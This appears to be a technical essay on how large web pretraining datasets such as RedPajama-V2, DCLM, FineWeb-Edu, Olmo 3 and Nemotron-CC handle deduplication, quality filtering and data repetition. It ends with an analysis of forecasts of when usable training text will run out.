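RedPajama-V2 and Olmo 3 both removed identical pages across all their snapshots. RedPajama-V2 removed 41% of its English documents, against 67% for Olmo 3. The text they compared probably explains much of the difference. RedPajama-V2 hashed the WET files before any cleaning, so a new headline in a sidebar was enough to make two copies of an article look different. Olmo 3 hashed text from which an extractor had already removed most of the menus and sidebars. The share of pages removed as exact duplicates therefore depends on the extractor too, and RedPajama-V2's 30.4 trillion tokens must still include many near duplicates.

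The removal rate also varies by language. RedPajama-V2's English part lost 45% of its tokens, the German, French and Spanish parts lost 27–28%, and the Italian part lost 21%. Applying an English removal rate to another language could therefore considerably underestimate how many tokens survive.

Dolma used exact matching at every stage. Keeping one page per web address removed 53.2% of documents, and removing identical pages cut 14.9% of the rest. A later pass removed 18.7% of paragraphs as duplicates. Repeat visits to the same address account for most of the loss, as in FineWeb's test, even though Dolma used only 25 snapshots.

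DCLM's 31% reduction seems small for a method that catches near duplicates, and sharding is the likely reason. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Li and colleagues write that DCLM-Baseline, the 3.8 trillion tokens left after their quality classifier, would shrink to about 2 trillion without exact duplicates and about 1 trillion without near duplicates. Each text therefore appears nearly four times in the dataset on average, counting near duplicates.

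Olmo 3 removed identical pages across the whole corpus, which takes relatively little compute, and split the corpus into shards for the more demanding searches. It ran MinHash within each of 32 shards, then cut repeated passages within each of 57 shards, which removed another 14% of the text. That left 9.7 billion documents and 8.14 trillion tokens. Five near-identical versions of an article would mostly have survived the MinHash stage, because they would usually have landed in different shards.

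When copies are removed across snapshots, the totals for English text vary less than the removal rates. FineWeb's rejected version has 4 trillion tokens, TxT360 has 4.83 trillion and RefinedWeb has about 5 trillion. All three come from most of the archive and went through language and rule-based filters, but no quality classifier. Olmo 3's total is higher, probably because near duplicates in different shards were not removed and its extractor keeps more text. A reasonable estimate is therefore that those filters leave 4 to 5 trillion English tokens when each text is counted roughly once.

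## Selecting pages by quality score

After applying rule-based filters and removing duplicates, some teams rank the remaining pages by a quality score and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Published cutoffs keep between 9% and 41% of tokens.

### Three ways to score a page

CCNet measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia's text. The model predicts each word from the four before it, and the page's perplexity measures how badly those predictions fit. CCNet then sorts pages into three groups by perplexity. Weber and colleagues kept all three groups in the raw text of RedPajama-V2, which has 123.7 trillion tokens, but their total of 30.4 trillion counts only the two groups with lower perplexity, after deduplication. Before deduplication, those two groups contain 50.7 trillion tokens, which is 41% of the raw tokens but only 29% of the documents,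 because pages in the third group are much shorter. Their share of tokens is between 40% and 44% in each of the five languages, and varies much less by language than the deduplication rate does.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier to recognize clear explanations. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random pages from their filtered web text, and the other half were good examples, made up of instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Keeping the highest-scoring tenth of pages reduced the data from 13.7% of the original documents to 1.4%. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

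The same team compared several scores by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The models reached 27.5 on CORE without any quality score, 29.0 with a perplexity ranking similar to CCNet's, and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. Ranking pages by how many others link to them, as search engines do, gave 26.1, which is lower than using no quality score.

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had the large language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages. Running this model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier on the ratings. The classifier still took 6,000 GPU hours to score the 15 trillion tokens. A minimum score of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion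 tokens, or 9%. A minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, or 36%, as Su, Kong and colleagues report in *Nemotron-CC* (2025).

### Why the thresholds are strict

Li and colleagues chose their cutoff by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each:

| Share of pages kept | CORE (22 tasks) | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
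| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

The strictest cutoff did best on CORE, but it tied with the 15% cutoff on the full set of tasks. The MMLU scores are weak evidence, since random guessing gives 25%.

The choice of good examples mattered more than the cutoff. When a classifier that used Wikipedia pages as the good examples also kept 10% of pages, a model trained on those pages scored 35.7 on CORE, compared with 38.7 when the better classifier kept 20%. Two datasets with the same retention rate can therefore differ a lot in quality.

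Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with unfiltered FineWeb by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33% with unfiltered FineWeb, and 57% on ARC, a test of school science questions, up from 46%. They chose a minimum score of 3 because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and on other tests, such as HellaSwag. However, the filter removes many pages about business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web text.

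All of these runs were short relative to the data. A run of 138 billion tokens uses less than 4% of DCLM-Baseline, so a strict cutoff does no harm, because it still leaves more good pages than the run can use. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length would go through DCLM-Baseline four times, and the model would train on each text about 15 times, because the dataset still contains many near duplicates. The alternative to repeating good pages that often is to add mediocre pages the model hasn't trained on yet. The cutoff that works best in a short run could therefore do worse than a looser one in a long run.

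Su and colleagues compared the two FineWeb-Edu thresholds in a longer run, training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset being tested. Both models averaged 53.2 across ten benchmarks. The model trained on the stricter version scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.9 against 42.4) and much lower on HellaSwag (70.7 against 75.4). The looser threshold gave four times as many tokens without lowering the average score, although the larger model may explain part of the difference from the earlier tests.

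### Nemotron-CC

Su and colleagues at Nvidia argue that filters like these discard about 90% of the data and leave too little for long training runs. They built Nemotron-CC from 99 snapshots to show that a team could keep more.

Nemotron-CC first changed the text extractor and the filtering rules. On 13 snapshots, switching from trafilatura to jusText gave about 30% more high-quality tokens, as judged by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The usual rule-based filters were removing 18% of the high-quality tokens, so Nemotron-CC applied them only to lower-quality pages.

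They then combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones built like FineWeb-Edu's. Each classifier ranked every page from 0 to 19, and the page kept its highest rank, so it needed a high rank from only one of the three. Classifiers' ratings differ widely. On one snapshot, only 10% of the pages rated highly by the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifier were rated highly by both. In a test on 13 snapshots, the combination labeled 25% of tokens high-quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers, and the resulting model did slightly better than those produced using any one classifier.

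Finally, a language model with 12 billion parameters rewrote some of the text. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens of cleaner prose, and 451 billion tokens of high-quality text into 1.5 trillion tokens of summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers.

Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion original and 1.9 trillion synthetic. The table compares it with the stricter datasets, using Su and colleagues' estimates of how much text remains after removing near duplicates. The last column divides 15 trillion by the number of distinct tokens, with synthetic text counted as distinct.

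| Dataset | Total | Distinct original text | Synthetic text | Times a 15T-token run would show each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, minimum score 3 | 1.3T | 0.2T | none | 75 |
| FineWeb-Edu, minimum score 2 | 5.4T | 1.1T | none | 14 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T | 1.0T | none | 15 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3T | 4.4T | 1.9T | 2.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1T | 0.6T | 0.5T | 14 |

Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion original tokens are about what other pipelines keep after language filters, rules and global deduplication, before any quality score, because Nemotron-CC mostly labels pages by quality and leaves users to choose. Its two best tiers contain 553 and 504 billion original tokens, together about as much as the distinct text in DCLM-Baseline. The full dataset has about four times as much original text, but most of the difference is text of medium quality or below.

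In the 1-trillion-token runs, models trained on the full dataset were still about as good as those trained on DCLM, scoring 53.0 against 53.4 on MMLU and slightly higher on average. Training on the high-quality part gave an MMLU score of 59.0. Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that the dataset works for a long run, but they didn't train a model on DCLM-Baseline for the same length, so we don't know whether a small, repeated dataset would have done worse.

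The synthetic tokens also need a separate count because they restate the originals, but they seem more useful than plain repetition. When the team replaced four of eight copies of the best pages with rewritten versions, the average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7. The team didn't check whether the rewritten text was accurate.

Later releases have grown mainly by adding rewritten text. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025), version 2.1 added over 2.5 trillion tokens, 2.1 trillion of them rewritten from text in the second-best tier. The rest comes from three new snapshots and pages translated into English. Nvidia has also released specialized sets, including the 133 billion tokens of mathematical pages described in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025).

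Some developers use only part of the larger dataset. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web text came mostly from Nemotron-CC and its successors. Its developers repeated the highest-quality and synthetic tiers several times and left out the medium tier, even though the first phase of training used about 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia did include medium-quality text when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano.

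### Repeating a small dataset

Fang (who also worked on DCLM), Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* whether it is better to train repeatedly on a strictly filtered dataset or once on a larger, less filtered one. They compared DCLM-Baseline with the text it was selected from, which is ten times larger. In each comparison, one model trained ten times on a small set of DCLM-Baseline pages and the other trained once on ten times as much text from the larger dataset, so both trained on the same total number of tokens.

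Repeating data does harm, which changing the training settings can partly remedy. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorize individual texts. The table gives CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

| Passes over the data | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
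|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the best setting for each, ten passes scored 2.7 points lower than one pass over fresh text of the same quality, but still did better than one pass over the looser dataset. The result held across a wide range of training budgets.

This is a good answer to the 90% objection, but the tests covered only about ten repetitions of each text. The small sets they used contained few duplicates, so the model saw each text about once per pass, over ten passes. The full DCLM-Baseline already contains nearly four versions of each text, so a model would reach the same level of repetition after about 10 trillion tokens. Training on 15 trillion would involve more repetition than the experiment tested, and a far larger dataset. Fang and colleagues expect a more loosely filtered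 dataset, repeated a couple of times, to work better when data is much scarcer than computing power.

They also tested whether to repeat some pages more than others. They cut DCLM-Baseline to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. The model trained on a random sample scored 44.4 on CORE, but removing near duplicates before sampling lowered the score to 41.7. The likely reason is that good pages tend to have more copies, so a random sample includes more of them. Keeping only pages that had at least seven copies, and just one copy of each, raised the score to 45.8, though this discarded over 96% of the documents. When they had less distinct text to choose from, the best method was to include more copies of pages with higher quality scores, up to five.

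Olmo 3 used this approach on a full dataset. After removing duplicates, it sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and set how often to repeat each group. One example in the report drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times, the maximum allowed. In a small test, this kind of repetition worked better than using the best quarter of the pages once.

The web part of the final training mix has 4.51 trillion tokens, equal to 55% of the 8.14 trillion in the pool, but it draws on only 3.15 billion of the pool's 9.67 billion documents, or about a third. The 4.51 trillion therefore includes repeated text, and the amount of distinct text is smaller.

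### From a raw pool to a usable stock

Forecasts of when AI developers will run out of text have to make the same adjustments for the whole web. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known forecast in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that they later revised with estimates for 2024. They estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 100 to 260 trillion, and that the web indexed by search engines contains 510 trillion.

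The Common Crawl figure is about half the size of DCLM-Pool. At the paper's average of 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, it equals about 74 billion pages, but the archive had over 250 billion by then. The estimate therefore probably excludes most repeat crawls of the same page.

Villalobos and colleagues then apply two adjustments. They assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making models much worse. They also assume that repetition makes the usable text worth three to five times its size. The second range comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who estimated a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. Taking values near the middle of both ranges reproduces their main result:

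510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion

The 400 trillion are "effective" tokens, meaning the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in one pass. The actual text is about 100 trillion tokens long. The median forecast was that training runs would reach this limit in 2028.

The same calculation for Common Crawl gives about 26 trillion usable tokens, or 100 trillion effective ones. That looks high compared with the datasets teams have built. Global deduplication and filtering rules leave 4 to 5 trillion English tokens, and English makes up between 36% and 49% of the archive. If text in other languages survives at the same rate, the total would be 8 to 14 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the 13 to 52 trillion that the paper's range implies.

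One reason may be that the 130 trillion tokens still include copies of the same article from different sites. Another is that Villalobos and colleagues assumed RefinedWeb's filters remove about 30% of the text, while its rules alone removed about half of the text they were applied to.

The allowance for repetition also applies to a finished dataset. DCLM-Baseline's 1 trillion distinct tokens would be worth 3 to 5 trillion, and Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion would be worth 13 to 22 trillion. Only Nemotron-CC could be enough for a run of 15 trillion tokens. However, this calculation treats all tokens as equally useful, and Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over high-quality text can work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality set.
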